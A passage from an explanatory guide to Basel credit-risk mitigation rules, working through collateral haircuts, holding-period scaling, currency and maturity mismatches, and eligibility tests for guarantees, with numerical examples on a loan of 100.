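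### Collateral that is eligible but brings no relief

Being on the list doesn't guarantee a lower requirement under the simple approach, because the collateral's weight must also be lower than the borrower's. This table shows risk-weighted assets for a loan of 100 with 80 of each kind of collateral, in countries that allow ratings:

| Collateral worth 80 | Borrower weighted at 100% | Borrower weighted at 50% |
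|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 |
| Cash in the same currency | 20 | 10 |
| Zero-weighted government bonds, with the floor | 36 | 26 |
| Zero-weighted government bonds, discounted by 20% | 36 | 18 |
| Company bonds rated AA | 36 | 26 |
| Company bonds rated A | 60 | 50 |
| Company bonds rated BBB | 80 | 50 |
| Government bonds rated BB | 100 | 50 |
| Main-index shares | 100 | 50 |

Ordinary listed shares bring no relief to any borrower in the standard rating tables, because CRE20 gives the shares a weight of 250% and the highest weight in those tables is 150%. The formula would give 220 for the company's loan, but the figure stays at 100 because protection can never raise the requirement.

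The treatment of gold is less clear. CRE20 gives bullion a zero weight only to the extent that the bank has matching bullion liabilities, and weights other assets at 100%. Under a literal reading, pledged gold usually does not lower the risk weight of a loan to a borrower weighted at 100%, although gold is second on the Committee's list of eligible collateral. A bank whose customers mostly pledge shares or gold therefore has a strong reason to choose the comprehensive approach, where the credit for collateral depends only on how far its price might fall, not on its risk weight.

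## Calculating relief under the comprehensive approach

Under the comprehensive approach, the bank values collateral at the price it could probably get after a bad few weeks in the market, then subtracts that amount from the loan. Because the collateral's own risk weight doesn't affect the calculation, even shares and BBB bonds can provide substantial capital relief.

### The exposure formula

For a loan with collateral, the bank calculates an adjusted exposure, written E*:

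E* = max{0, E × (1 + He) − C × (1 − Hc − Hfx)}

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *CRE22 Standardised approach* defines the symbols as follows:

- E is the current value of the exposure, here the loan of 100.
- He is the haircut on the exposure. It raises E when the bank has handed over something whose price can move.
- C is the current value of the collateral.
- Hc is the haircut on the collateral.
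- Hfx is an extra haircut, 8% before scaling, for collateral in a different currency from the loan. Otherwise it is zero.

The bank multiplies E* by the borrower's risk weight to get risk-weighted assets. Because E* cannot fall below zero, surplus collateral on one loan does not reduce the capital requirement on another. If the pledge ends before the loan does, the bank reduces the collateral's value further before subtracting it.

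For an ordinary loan, He is zero. The Reserve Bank of India explains in its directions to banks that the lender has paid out cash, so market prices do not change what the borrower owes, and only the collateral needs a haircut.

The exposure haircut, He, matters when the bank hands over securities. A bank that has borrowed 100 in cash against bonds worth 105 could lose more than the difference of 5 if the lender fails, because the bonds might rise in price before the bank can replace them. For AA-rated corporate bonds with four years to maturity, the haircut for this kind of deal is 2.83%, and E* is 105 × 1.0283 − 100, or about 8.0.

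When a bank lends out securities that are not eligible as collateral, through a repo or securities loan, it must apply a 30% haircut, which increases the calculated exposure. A bank that receives such securities gets no credit for them. The PRA Rulebook, which contains Britain's version of the rules from January 2027, gives these securities the same haircut as shares outside a main index, which is 30% over ten days but 21.2% for a repo.

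The British rules also set the order of calculation for a loan that the bank has promised but the borrower has not yet drawn. Banks normally count only a percentage of such a promise, since the borrower may never use it. Suppose a promise of 100 counts at 40%, and the collateral is worth 75.5 after haircuts. The bank must subtract the collateral from the full 100 to reach 24.5, then take 40% of that, for an exposure of 9.8. If it took the 40% first, the collateral would cover the resulting 40 and the exposure would be zero.

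### The haircut table

The Committee's standard haircuts assume that the bank revalues the collateral daily, can call for more of it daily, and needs ten business days to close out the deal. In countries that allow agencies' ratings, the haircuts for bonds are as follows, in per cent:

| Issuer and rating of the bond | Up to 1 year left | Over 1, up to 3 | Over 3, up to 5 | Over 5, up to 10 | Over 10 |
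|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, AAA to AA– | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Government, A+ to BBB– | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Government, BB+ to BB– | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Other issuers, AAA to AA– | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Other issuers, A+ to BBB– | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Securitisations, AAA to AA– | 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Securitisations, A+ to BBB– | 4 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 |

Eligible unrated bank bonds belong in the "Other issuers, A+ to BBB–" row. The haircut is 20% for gold and for shares and convertible bonds in a main index, 30% for other listed shares and convertible bonds, and zero for cash in the loan's currency. An investment fund takes the highest haircut that applies to any security it may buy, but a bank that can look through to the fund's actual holdings may use the weighted average of their haircuts. "Government" includes development banks with a 0% risk weight and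 public bodies that the supervisor treats as part of the state. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has used these figures since January 2023.

Haircuts rise with maturity because long bonds lose more of their value when market yields rise. The Bank of Mauritius' *Guideline on Standardised Approach to Credit Risk* (2008) still lets banks estimate their own haircuts, an option the Basel Committee has withdrawn. The guideline tells banks to group bonds by issuer, rating, remaining maturity and modified duration, which directly measures how sensitive a bond's price is to yields. The Basel table uses all of these except modified duration.

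That omission matters most for long government bonds. A six-year bond and a 30-year bond from the same AAA-rated government both have a haircut of 4%. If both have 4% coupons and yield 4%, a rise in yields of about three quarters of a percentage point would reduce the six-year bond's value by 4%, but a rise of only about a quarter of a point would do the same to the 30-year bond. The table reflects this risk better for company bonds because it has a separate haircut for those of more than ten years, though a 12-year and a 40-year bond still share that haircut.

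Lower-rated bonds have larger haircuts because their prices also depend on whether investors expect the issuer to pay, and they have fewer buyers after bad news. Haircuts rise unevenly as ratings fall. A government bond with less than a year left has a haircut of 1% at BBB– and 15% at BB+, one notch lower. Shares need a large haircut because they have no repayment date to anchor the price, and shareholders are paid last if the company fails. Shares outside a main index have larger haircuts because they tend to trade less, so a large sale moves the price more.

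Countries that do not allow credit ratings use a coarser table of haircuts. Government bonds get the top band's haircuts if the issuer's risk weight is 0%, the second band's if it is 20% or 50%, and a 15% haircut if it is 100%. All other eligible bonds get the haircuts for A+ to BBB–, however creditworthy the issuer. A four-year bond from an AA-rated company therefore has a 6% haircut in these countries, compared with 4% where the bank can use the rating.

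### Holding periods and the scaling formula

Ten business days is too long for some deals and too short for others. The holding period is the time over which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision assumes prices can move before the bank closes out the transaction, and its minimum length depends on the type of deal:

| Transaction | Minimum holding period | Haircut on a four-year AA company bond |
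|---|---|---|
| Repos and securities lending | 5 business days | 2.83% |
| Derivatives traded directly between two parties, and margin lending | 10 business days | 4.00% |
| Secured loans | 20 business days | 5.66% |

The first two kinds of deal usually let either party make margin calls, which is known as remargining. If the counterparty misses a call, the bank knows within a day that something is wrong and can start selling the collateral. With an ordinary secured loan, the collateral may lose value for weeks while the borrower keeps up its payments, and the bank generally has no right to ask for more collateral.

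To convert a figure from the table, the bank uses this formula:

H = H10 × √((NR + TM − 1) ÷ 10)

H10 is the ten-day haircut from the table, and TM is the minimum holding period. NR is the number of business days between revaluations for a secured loan, or between margin calls for the other deals. With daily revaluation, NR is 1 and the numerator is TM. The haircut for a secured loan is then the table's figure multiplied by √2, or about 1.41.

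If the bank revalues the collateral less often than daily, its latest price may be out of date when the borrower defaults. With weekly revaluation, the price may be four business days older than with daily revaluation. The formula adds those four days to the 20 business days the bank needs to sell the collateral, for a total of 24.

The square root comes from the standard assumption that each day's price move is independent of the last and equally variable. Gains and losses then partly cancel out over time, and the typical size of the total move grows with the square root of the number of days, so quadrupling the holding period doubles the haircut. The assumption is reasonable in calm markets but weaker in a crisis, when one day's forced sales often cause the next day's, and a fall over 20 days can be much more than 1.41 times the fall over ten.

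### The loan of 100 under the comprehensive approach

Suppose the company pledges another company's AA-rated bonds, worth 80 and maturing in four years, for the life of the loan. The table gives a haircut of 4%. The bank revalues the bonds daily, so the scaled haircut is 4% × √2, or 5.66%. The collateral counts as 80 × (1 − 0.0566), or 75.5, and E* is 24.5. At the company's risk weight of 100%, required capital is 1.96. For the same bonds, the simple approach gives risk-weighted assets of 36 and required capital of 2.88.

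Less frequent revaluation raises the haircut as follows:

| Revaluation | NR | Haircut | E* | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1 | 5.66% | 24.5 | 1.96 |
| Weekly | 5 | 6.20% | 25.0 | 2.00 |
| Monthly | 20 | 7.90% | 26.3 | 2.11 |
| Every six months | 125 | 15.18% | 32.1 | 2.57 |

Moving from daily to weekly revaluation raises the capital requirement only slightly, by about €35,000 on a loan of €100 million. The annual cost of that capital is a fraction of the €35,000, so a bank with few secured loans could reasonably decide that daily revaluation is not worth the effort.

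The haircut also changes as the bonds age. After a year they have three years left and move into the next band, with a 3% haircut before scaling. With the price still at 80 and daily revaluation, E* falls to 23.4. A downgrade to A+ on the first day would instead have raised E* to 26.8. A later downgrade to BB+ would make the bonds ineligible and return E* to 100.

### Longer holding periods for difficult collateral and disputed margin calls

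CRE22 lengthens the standard holding periods where the bank may be unable to find a buyer or the two sides may disagree on what the collateral is worth. The rules apply to netting sets, which are groups of deals with one counterparty under a single netting agreement.

If a netting set contains more than 5,000 trades at any point in a quarter, the bank must use a holding period of at least 20 business days throughout the next quarter, since closing so many positions would take time. A set that mixes repos with other capital-market deals needs a holding period of at least ten business days.

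A set with even one trade involving illiquid collateral also needs at least 20 days. The bank must treat collateral as illiquid if, under stress, there would be no continuously active market in which it could get several price quotations within two days without moving the market or accepting a discount. Examples include trades that the bank does not value daily and repos on securities valued by a model with unobservable inputs.

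Under the third rule, the bank must double a netting set's holding period for the next two quarters if, in the past two, the set has had more than two margin-call disputes that lasted longer than the bank's own estimate of the margin period of risk. That period is roughly the time from the last successful exchange of collateral to the closing of a defaulter's positions.

The effects of these rules can compound. A repo on four-year AA corporate bonds starts with a five-day holding period and a haircut of 2.83%. If the netting set contains illiquid collateral, the holding period rises to 20 days and the haircut doubles to 5.66%. Repeated long disputes over margin calls then raise the holding period to 40 days and the haircut to 8%.

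The dispute rule is unusual because a poor record raises the haircut automatically, and two quarters without further long disputes lower it again, without the supervisor having to estimate anything. The rule also depends less on market prices than the rest of the method, so it would be among the easiest parts to adapt to AI safeguards, which have no market prices.

None of this raises the haircut on the company's loan. An ordinary secured loan has a 20-day holding period, and CRE22 doesn't lengthen it if the pledged bonds are hard to sell. The bank and its supervisor have to address that liquidity risk through the eligibility tests and the controls on residual risk.

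### Baskets of collateral and the zero haircut

If the borrower pledges several assets, the bank averages their haircuts by value:

H = Σ ai × Hi

Here ai is each asset's share of the total value and Hi is its haircut. Suppose the 80 of collateral consists of 50 in the four-year AA bonds and 30 in main-index shares. They make up 62.5% and 37.5% of the total, so the average haircut is 0.625 × 4% + 0.375 × 20%, or 10%. Scaling this for a secured loan raises it to 14.14%, which gives an E* of 31.3.

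This is the same result the bank would get by discounting each asset separately, so the formula gives no credit for diversification. Bonds and shares do not always fall together, so a mixed basket will often be safer than its average haircut implies. The formula also ignores the added risk of concentration. Bonds worth 80 from a single company get the same haircut as bonds worth 80 from 40 companies in different industries, although one piece of bad news could lower the value of all the single company's bonds.

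Supervisors may allow a zero haircut for repos with core market participants, under the same conditions as the 0% risk weight in the simple approach.

Suppose a bank lends 100 in cash to an AA-rated bank against 100 of four-year AAA government bonds. With the normal repo haircut of 1.41%, E* is 1.41, and at a risk weight of 20% the required capital is about 0.02. The exemption reduces it to zero. The saving is trivial on one deal, but dealers do these trades in such volume that it affects which markets they find worth serving.

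The PRA Rulebook is slightly looser than the Basel text on repos longer than a day, requiring either daily revaluation or daily remargining rather than both. Under the Basel text, if a supervisor exempts repos in its own government's securities, other supervisors may let their banks use the exemption for the same transactions.

### Choosing between the two approaches

A bank can use only one of the two approaches in its banking book, so it has to compare them across all its secured loans. With 80 of collateral behind the company's loan, four years left on any bonds and daily revaluation, risk-weighted assets are as follows:

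| Collateral worth 80 | Scaled haircut | Comprehensive approach | Simple approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in the same currency | 0% | 20.0 | 20 |
| AAA government bonds | 2.83% | 22.3 | 36 |
| Company bonds rated AA | 5.66% | 24.5 | 36 |
| Company bonds rated A | 8.49% | 26.8 | 60 |
| Company bonds rated BBB | 8.49% | 26.8 | 80 |
| Government bonds rated BB | 21.21% | 37.0 | 100 |
| Main-index shares | 28.28% | 42.6 | 100 |
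| Other listed shares | 42.43% | 53.9 | 100 (not eligible) |

The gap is widest for BB government bonds, followed by main-index shares and BBB company bonds. It arises because the simple approach assumes that after a default the bank keeps the collateral and depends on its issuer. The comprehensive approach assumes the bank sells the collateral within about 20 business days and is then no longer exposed to the issuer. If the sale goes through, 26.8 is the better estimate for the BBB bonds, since a BBB company is very unlikely to fail in those few weeks. If the bank can't sell because the market has too few buyers, it is left holding 80 of BBB bonds, and the simple approach's figure looks more sensible.

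For collateral worth no more than the loan, there is a quick way to tell which method gives more relief. Write r for the borrower's risk weight, c for the weight the secured part takes under the simple approach, including the 20% floor, and H for the scaled haircut. The simple approach reduces risk-weighted assets by C × (r − c), and the comprehensive approach by C × r × (1 − H). The second is larger when:

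H < c ÷ r

For a borrower weighted at 100% and collateral weighted at 20%, the comprehensive approach gives lower risk-weighted assets than the simple approach if the haircut is below 20%. For a borrower weighted at 150%, the haircut must be below 13.3%. An AA corporate bond with more than ten years left has a scaled haircut of 16.97%, so the simple approach gives the lower figure for the 150% borrower. On a loan of 100 backed by 80 of these bonds, risk-weighted assets are 46 under the simple approach and 50.4 under the comprehensive approach.

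Infrequent revaluation can also make the comprehensive approach give less relief than the simple one. For the company's loan, with long AA bonds as collateral, the comprehensive approach gives more relief if the bank revalues weekly but less if it revalues every two weeks. If the bank revalues only every six months, the haircut reaches 45.5% and risk-weighted assets are 56.4, while under the simple approach they stay at 36. The simple approach is therefore most generous, relative to the comprehensive one, to banks that take long bonds and seldom check their price, which is hard to defend on risk grounds.

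The ban on using both methods limits how far a bank can exploit these differences. Suppose a bank has two loans of 100, each with 80 of collateral. One is to a borrower weighted at 150% and is secured by the long AA bonds. The other is to the company and is secured by four-year BBB bonds. Total risk-weighted assets are 126 under the simple approach and 77.2 under the comprehensive approach. If the bank could choose the approach for each loan, it would report 72.8.

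A small bank whose customers mostly pledge deposits has little reason to use the comprehensive approach, because both methods give the same result for cash in the loan's currency and the simple approach needs no haircuts or scaling. A bank that takes shares or lower-rated bonds will usually want the comprehensive approach, as will a bank whose borrowers pledge more than they owe. For example, AA bonds worth 106 are enough to reduce E* on the company's loan to zero under the comprehensive approach, but they leave risk-weighted assets of 20 under the simple approach.

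Some banks have to use the comprehensive method for part of their business. Basel II required it for repos in the trading book, and the Bank of Mauritius still does. The PRA Rulebook allows the simple method only for exposures under the standardised approach, so a British bank that also uses internal ratings cannot use the simple method for all its exposures. Once a bank has built the systems for the comprehensive method, extending them to ordinary loans costs less.

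### Common errors

The correct E* for the company's loan, with four-year AA bonds and daily revaluation, is 24.5. Several easy mistakes give a different figure:

| Mistake | Haircut used | E* |
|---|---|---|
| Taking 4% from the table without scaling it | 4.00% | 23.2 |
| Using the five-day haircut for repos | 2.83% | 22.3 |
| Reading the government row instead of the company row | 2.83% | 22.3 |
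| Scaling twice | 8.00% | 26.4 |
| Adding 30% to the loan itself | 5.66% | 54.5 |

Anyone who works from both the British and the Basel texts risks scaling a haircut twice. The PRA Rulebook prints separate haircuts for five, ten and 20 days, and its formula for less frequent revaluation divides by the actual holding period, whereas the Basel formula divides by ten. Each version gives 6.20% for weekly revaluation. But the British 20-day figure of 5.66% is already scaled for the holding period, so a bank that puts it into the Basel formula scales it again.

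The last mistake is applying an exposure haircut to a cash loan, which has none. The Basel table for countries that don't allow ratings has a row labelled "other exposure types" with a haircut of 30%, and the Reserve Bank of India has similar wording for "unrated" exposures. An officer might well think this covers a loan to an unrated company. The error at least makes the bank hold too much capital.

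AA– is in the top rating band and A+ is in the second, so a bank that treats all "A" ratings alike will use a 4% haircut where it should use 6%. The Basel table uses the bond's rating, which can be lower than the issuer's if other creditors have a prior claim. It also uses the time left until the bond matures, so a ten-year bond issued six years ago belongs in the column for three to five years.

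A stale price can distort E* more than a misread haircut. Suppose the bank's data supplier still shows the bonds at 80 when a buyer would now pay only 72. The bank reports an E* of 24.5, but the correct price gives 32.1. The haircut is meant to cover a fall in price after the last valuation, and the price has already fallen by more than the haircut covers.

Such errors are hard to spot because a supplier may repeat the last traded price every day for a bond that has not traded in a month. A bank that loads this price each morning appears to revalue daily, but the real interval is closer to 20 business days and the haircut should be 7.90%. The Reserve Bank of India's liquidity test would catch many of these cases. A company bond passes if it traded on an exchange on at least 90% of trading days in the past year, and a bank can also cite at least 25 trades of normal size in the issuer's securities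 over the past month.

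## Adjusting for protection in another currency or of shorter maturity

The E* of 24.5 on the company's loan applies only if the pledged bonds are in the same currency as the loan and the pledge lasts all four years. A bank often cannot get both. The company may hold only bonds in another currency, or may agree to pledge them for only two years. Either one reduces the collateral the bank can count, and for this loan the shorter pledge reduces it far more than the currency difference does.

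### The currency haircut

Suppose the loan is in euros and the AA-rated bonds are in dollars. The company defaults, and the bank sells the bonds at the dollar price it expected. If the dollar has fallen by 10% against the euro, the bank collects 72 instead of 80. In its 2001 proposal, the Basel Committee called this a contingent risk, because the bank loses money only if the borrower defaults and the collateral's currency has also fallen. A bank that owns dollars gains or loses with every move in the exchange rate, whether or not anyone defaults.

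The haircut for this risk, Hfx, is 8% for a ten-day holding period with daily revaluation. The bank scales it in the same way as the haircut on the bonds, so for a secured loan it becomes 8% × √2, or 11.3%. The bank then adds the two haircuts together:

80 × (1 − 0.0566 − 0.1131) = 66.4

E* rises from 24.5 to 33.6, and the capital requirement rises from 1.96 to 2.69. The currency haircut also applies to cash in a foreign currency, so a dollar deposit of 80 would count as 70.9. If the bank revalued its collateral only every six months, the currency haircut alone would be 30.4%.

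Adding the haircuts assumes that the worst fall in the bonds and the worst fall in the dollar happen together. If the two moved independently, a combined haircut of about 12.6% would give the same degree of safety as the separate ones, and E* would be 30.1. The 2001 proposal would have let some banks estimate their own haircuts, but even those banks would have had to ignore any correlation between collateral prices and exchange rates. Adding the haircuts is cautious for most pairs of assets, but about right for the bonds of a government in trouble, because the bonds and the currency often fall in the same week.

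Guarantees and credit derivatives have their own version of the adjustment, which the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2004), the main text of Basel II, gives as:

GA = G × (1 − HFX)

G is the nominal amount of the protection and GA is the amount the bank may count. If an AA-rated bank guarantees 60 of the euro loan in dollars, GA is 60 × 0.92, or 55.2. The capital requirement is then 4.47, compared with 4.16 for a guarantee in euros.

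The haircut here is 8% because CRE22 starts from a ten-day period for guarantees and scales it up only if the bank revalues the protection less often than daily. In 2001 the Basel Committee proposed using the 20-day formula for any guarantee without margin calls, which would have made the haircut 11.3%. The lower figure makes some sense because the bank has nothing to sell and only needs to convert the guarantor's payment, though a guarantor can take longer to pay than the bank would take to sell a bond.

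Sometimes only part of what the bank is protecting is in a different currency from the protection. This is common in synthetic risk transfers, in which a bank pays investors to bear some of the losses on a pool of loans it keeps. Supervisors then base the adjustment on the proportion of the pool in other currencies, according to the Basel Committee's *Synthetic risk transfers* (2026).

### One number for every pair of currencies

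The same 8% haircut applies whether the bonds are in Danish kroner or Turkish lira. Denmark keeps the krone within 2.25% of a fixed rate against the euro, so the 20-business-day haircut of 11.3% on krone bonds securing a euro loan is more than twice the full width of the permitted band. For a currency with high inflation and a weak central bank, a fall of 11.3% over that period is unusual but plausible.

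The Basel Committee has not explained the 8% figure in the texts that set it. The 2001 proposal lists it as a "surcharge for fx risk" without deriving it, but does say that the standard haircuts as a group were meant to cover roughly 99% of price moves over ten days. If the 8% met that standard and exchange rates followed a normal distribution, it would correspond to annual volatility of about 17%. That is roughly twice the usual volatility of the euro–dollar rate, which suggests that the Committee had riskier currencies in mind or rounded up generously. The figure has stayed at 8% since, although the Committee has raised the haircut on gold from 15% to 20% and cut the one on BB-rated government bonds from 20% to 15%.

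Haircuts based on each currency pair's past volatility would usually be more accurate, but they would be far too small for a peg that is about to break. Until 15 January 2015, the Swiss central bank kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs, and the rate barely moved. When the bank dropped the limit, the franc rose by more than 10% within the day. A volatility table would have given a lender with franc loans and euro collateral a tiny haircut just before that loss. The flat 8% is larger than most stable pairs need, but it doesn't shrink when a peg keeps volatility low.

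A more serious fault is that the haircut is the same whichever of the two currencies the loan is in. Suppose a company that earns pesos borrows dollars and pledges peso bonds. If the peso loses 30% of its value, the company's debt becomes much harder to repay, and bonds that were worth 80 in dollars are worth 56. If the company instead borrows pesos and pledges dollar bonds, the same devaluation raises the collateral's value in pesos. Both pledges take an 11.3% haircut, although only the first is likely to fail when the bank needs it. The eligibility test for correlation between borrower and protection could exclude the peso bonds, but CRE22 doesn't mention currency there, so the bank or its supervisor would have to make the connection.

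### Why the simple approach has no currency adjustment

Under the simple approach, the dollar bonds give risk-weighted assets of 36, the same as euro bonds would. The Basel Committee relies on the 20% floor to cover exchange-rate risk. This works for top-rated government bonds, whose own weight is zero, because the floor adds 16 to risk-weighted assets as a safety margin. But the company's AA-rated bonds already have a 20% weight to cover the chance that their issuer defaults, so the floor adds nothing for the exchange rate.

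A currency mismatch therefore narrows the gap between the two approaches. With daily revaluation, the comprehensive approach still gives the lower figure, 33.6 against 36 under the simple approach. If the bank revalues the dollar bonds monthly, the comprehensive figure rises to 39.0 and the simple approach gives more relief.

### The maturity formula

In 2001 the Basel Committee saw good reasons for a bank to buy protection that ends before the loan does. A lender may be worried about a borrower's next year but not about the years after it, and the Committee did not want to discourage it from covering the period that worried it. So the rules give partial credit, except under the simple approach, which gives none. The 2004 text contains the formula that banks still use:

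Pa = P × (t − 0.25) ÷ (T − 0.25)

P is the value of the protection after haircuts, and Pa is the amount the bank may count. T is the time left on the loan and t is the time left on the protection, both in years and capped at five.

If the company pledges the euro bonds for two years, t is 2 and T is 4. The fraction is 1.75 ÷ 3.75, so the bank counts 46.7% of the bonds' post-haircut value of 75.5, which is 35.2, and E* is 64.8. If the company instead pledges dollar bonds for two years, the bank counts 46.7% of 66.4, which is 31.0.

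| Pledge of AA bonds worth 80 | Amount counted | E* | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same currency, four years | 75.5 | 24.5 | 1.96 |
| Other currency, four years | 66.4 | 33.6 | 2.69 |
| Same currency, two years | 35.2 | 64.8 | 5.18 |
| Other currency, two years | 31.0 | 69.0 | 5.52 |

A small maturity gap reduces the value of the protection only slightly. A pledge that ends one month before the loan keeps 97.8% of its value, so E* is 26.2. If the company pledges half the bonds for four years and half for two, the bank must treat them as two separate pieces of protection, and E* is 44.7.

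Protection that matures before the loan gets no credit if its original term was under one year or if it has less than three months left. These minimums apply only when there is a mismatch, so the cutoff is odd for short loans. A six-month pledge counts in full against a six-month loan but not at all against a seven-month loan. But the one-year minimum stops a bank from covering a long loan with a string of short pledges and claiming credit for each.

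The five-year cap favours long loans. If a five-year pledge protects a ten-year loan, t and T are both 5, so the pledge counts in full although it covers only half the loan's life. A year later, t is 4 while T is still 5, and the pledge counts for only 78.9%. Under the 2001 proposal, which used t ÷ T with no cap, the pledge would have counted for 50% from the start.

### Which dates count

The result depends heavily on t and T, and loan contracts and guarantees often contain options that could change both. CRE22 requires the bank to use the less favourable value of each. T is the longest time the borrower could take to pay, including any grace period, and t is the shortest time the protection could last. If the company may pay a month late, the loan's effective maturity is four years and one month, and a guarantee of exactly four years keeps 97.8% of its value.

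The protection's effective maturity often depends on a call option, which is a right to end the contract early. If the protection seller holds the option, the protection counts only up to the first date the seller could use it. The seller is most likely to cancel when the borrower is weakening, so the bank can't rely on the protection after that date. If the seller could cancel at will, the protection would be ineligible.

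If the bank itself holds the option to cancel, the contract normally counts for its full term, because the bank can choose to keep it. The exception is a contract that gives the bank a strong incentive to cancel. Suppose a four-year credit derivative on the company costs 1% a year for two years and 3% after that, and the bank may cancel when the price goes up. The bank would probably cancel, so the rules treat the contract as two-year protection. Otherwise a bank could buy two years of cover and claim four years of capital relief by adding two expensive years it never meant to pay for. The 2004 text also applied this treatment to contracts whose cost rose over time even if the borrower's credit quality stayed the same or improved. It required only a "positive" incentive to cancel, while the current version requires a "strong" one, so banks can now argue slightly more easily that a contract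 should count for its full term.

Supervisors generally treat the longest remaining maturity of any loan in a pool as the maturity of the whole pool. Extending one loan can therefore reduce the relief on hundreds of others. The Basel Committee reports that banks watch for such extensions and may remove the extended loan from the pool.

### How the credit runs out

On any given day, the credit for a pledge falls in a straight line as its remaining term gets shorter. But the loan gets shorter too, so over the life of a single pledge the credit falls slowly at first and then faster. This table follows the two-year pledge of euro bonds, assuming that they stay worth 75.5 after haircuts and that the company repays nothing early:

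| Time since the loan began | Left on pledge | Left on loan | Share counted | E* | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 years | 4 years | 46.7% | 64.8 | 5.18 |
| 6 months | 18 months | 3.5 years | 38.5% | 71.0 | 5.68 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 3 years | 27.3% | 79.4 | 6.35 |
| 18 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 11.1% | 91.6 | 7.33 |
| 21 months | 3 months | 2.25 years | 0% | 100 | 8.00 |

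Subtracting 0.25 from both t and T brings the credit down to zero at three months, so the requirement never jumps. The 2001 proposal would have caused a jump, because it recognised no mismatched protection with less than a year left. It would have credited the pledge at a third of its value after 12 months, for an E* of 74.8, and at nothing the next day.

### Whether a straight line fits the risk

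If a borrower is equally likely to default in every year of a loan, a pledge for half the loan's life covers about half the risk, and the formula's 46.7% is close. Few borrowers are like that. A strong company is unlikely to fail soon but may weaken over time, whereas a company already in difficulty is most at risk in the first year or two. With some made-up default rates for a four-year loan, the two-year pledge covers these shares of the total chance of default:

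| Chance of default in each year, if the company has survived so far | Share falling in the first two years |
|---|---|
| 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 51% |
| 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% | 31% |
| 4%, 3%, 2%, 1% | 71% |

The formula gives too much credit for short-term protection on borrowers who are likely to weaken, and too little for protection on borrowers who are weak now. Lenders with a short-term worry, whom the Committee wanted to encourage, are among those who get too little credit.

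If only the next 12 months count, the reduction looks too harsh for any borrower, because a pledge with two years left covers every default in that period, yet the bank may count less than half of it. The reduction makes more sense as a way to prepare for roll-off risk, since the bank may be unable to replace the pledge when it ends. Without the formula, the bank would hold capital of 1.96 for two years and then need 8 as soon as the pledge ended. With the formula, its capital requirement starts at 5.18 and reaches 8 three months before the pledge ends.

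However, the formula uses only dates, while the harm from losing protection also depends on the state of the economy. A bank can usually replace an expiring guarantee cheaply in good times, but in a recession guarantors charge more or withdraw, just when the bank's other loans are producing losses and capital is hard to raise. The Basel Committee warns of this problem in synthetic risk transfers, which cover 12% of the corporate loans of an average large or medium-sized European bank and more than a third at some. Banks can reduce the danger by staggering the dates when their deals end. But the market has grown during years of low credit losses, so there is little evidence of how investors would behave in a bad downturn. The BIS Quarterly Review's *The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers* (2026) judges the risks modest for now but says they could grow as banks depend more on protection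 from outside the banking system.

The formula also leaves out one kind of renewal risk. If the company pledges its bonds for the full four years, t equals T throughout and the bank makes no maturity adjustment. But if the company still needs the money after four years, and the bank lends it another 100 when it no longer has bonds to pledge, the requirement rises at once from 1.96 to 8.

Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, addresses this problem in its *Updated Pillar 2 method for assessing flowback risk associated with securitisation* (2021). In 2017 it had assumed that banks could often decline to renew loans when their protection expired, so the main harm would be a shortage of credit for borrowers. By 2021 it had concluded that banks would usually renew them to protect their reputations and avoid pushing borrowers into default. The loans would then return to the bank's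 capital calculation at their full risk weight, probably at a time of stress, and the standard requirements did not cover this risk.

Finansinspektionen therefore adds a capital requirement for a bank, usually a larger one, if returning loans would cut its total capital ratio by at least half a percentage point within 12 months, or if securitised loans exceed 15% of its exposures of the same type. Sweden's central bank supported the plan, and three lenders' associations opposed it. The method applies only to securitisations, so a Swedish bank that relied just as heavily on ordinary guarantees would not face the extra charge.

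## Recognising guarantees and credit derivatives

The value of a promise to pay depends on the wording of the contract and on whether the provider can pay. The promise has no market price, so a bank can't discount it for a possible fall in price over a few weeks, as it does with bonds. Instead, the Basel Committee sets requirements for the contract's clauses and, if the contract meets them, gives the covered part of the loan the provider's risk weight. If a bank rated A, with a risk weight of 30%, guarantees an entire loan of 100, the capital requirement falls from 8 to 2.40, but one badly drafted clause can make the guarantee ineligible and return the requirement to 8.

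### Tests for every contract

The Basel Committee sets five conditions in CRE22 that apply to guarantees and credit derivatives alike.

The contract must give the bank a direct claim on the provider. If the provider has only promised to support the company's parent, the bank depends on the parent to collect the money and pass it on. The exception is when a government backs another guarantor. The bank may then treat the loan as government-guaranteed without a direct claim on the government, if the government's promise covers all the credit risk, both promises meet the other tests, and no past case suggests that the cover is weaker than a direct government guarantee.

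The contract must refer explicitly to particular loans or a particular pool of loans, so that nobody can dispute what it covers. It must also be irrevocable unless the bank doesn't pay the provider's fee.

The contract must not let the provider unilaterally cancel the cover, change the agreed maturity afterwards, or raise the cost because the borrower's credit quality has fallen. Otherwise, a provider could triple its fee after a downgrade, and the cover might become too expensive to keep just when the bank needed it. A price rise on a fixed date, regardless of the borrower's condition, doesn't break this rule, although it may shorten the maturity the bank can count.

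Finally, the promise must be unconditional. CRE22 bars any clause "outside the direct control of the bank" that could release the provider from paying on time. A contract that requires the bank to submit its claim within 60 days can pass, because the bank controls whether it meets the deadline. A policy fails if it becomes void when the company has misstated its accounts, because the bank can't prevent the misstatement. A company close to failure also has the strongest motive to make one. Credit insurance policies often contain exclusions of this kind, so a bank may have to renegotiate them before it can claim capital relief.

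### Further tests for guarantees

When the company defaults, the bank must be able to pursue the guarantor promptly, without first suing the company. Otherwise the bank might wait years for a court to establish what the company could pay. The guarantor can pay everything owed in one sum or take over the company's future payments as they fall due.

The guarantor must have accepted the obligation explicitly in a document. A parent company's letter saying that it intends to support its subsidiary would not be enough.

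The guarantee should cover every kind of payment the borrower owes, including interest and fees. If it covers only the principal, the bank treats the rest as unsecured. For example, if the borrower owed 5 of unpaid interest on top of the 100 of principal, risk-weighted assets would be 30 for the principal and 5 for the interest. The same proportional method applies when the bank and the guarantor share every loss in a fixed ratio. If one takes the first losses and the other the later ones, the bank must use the securitisation rules.

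### Further tests for credit derivatives

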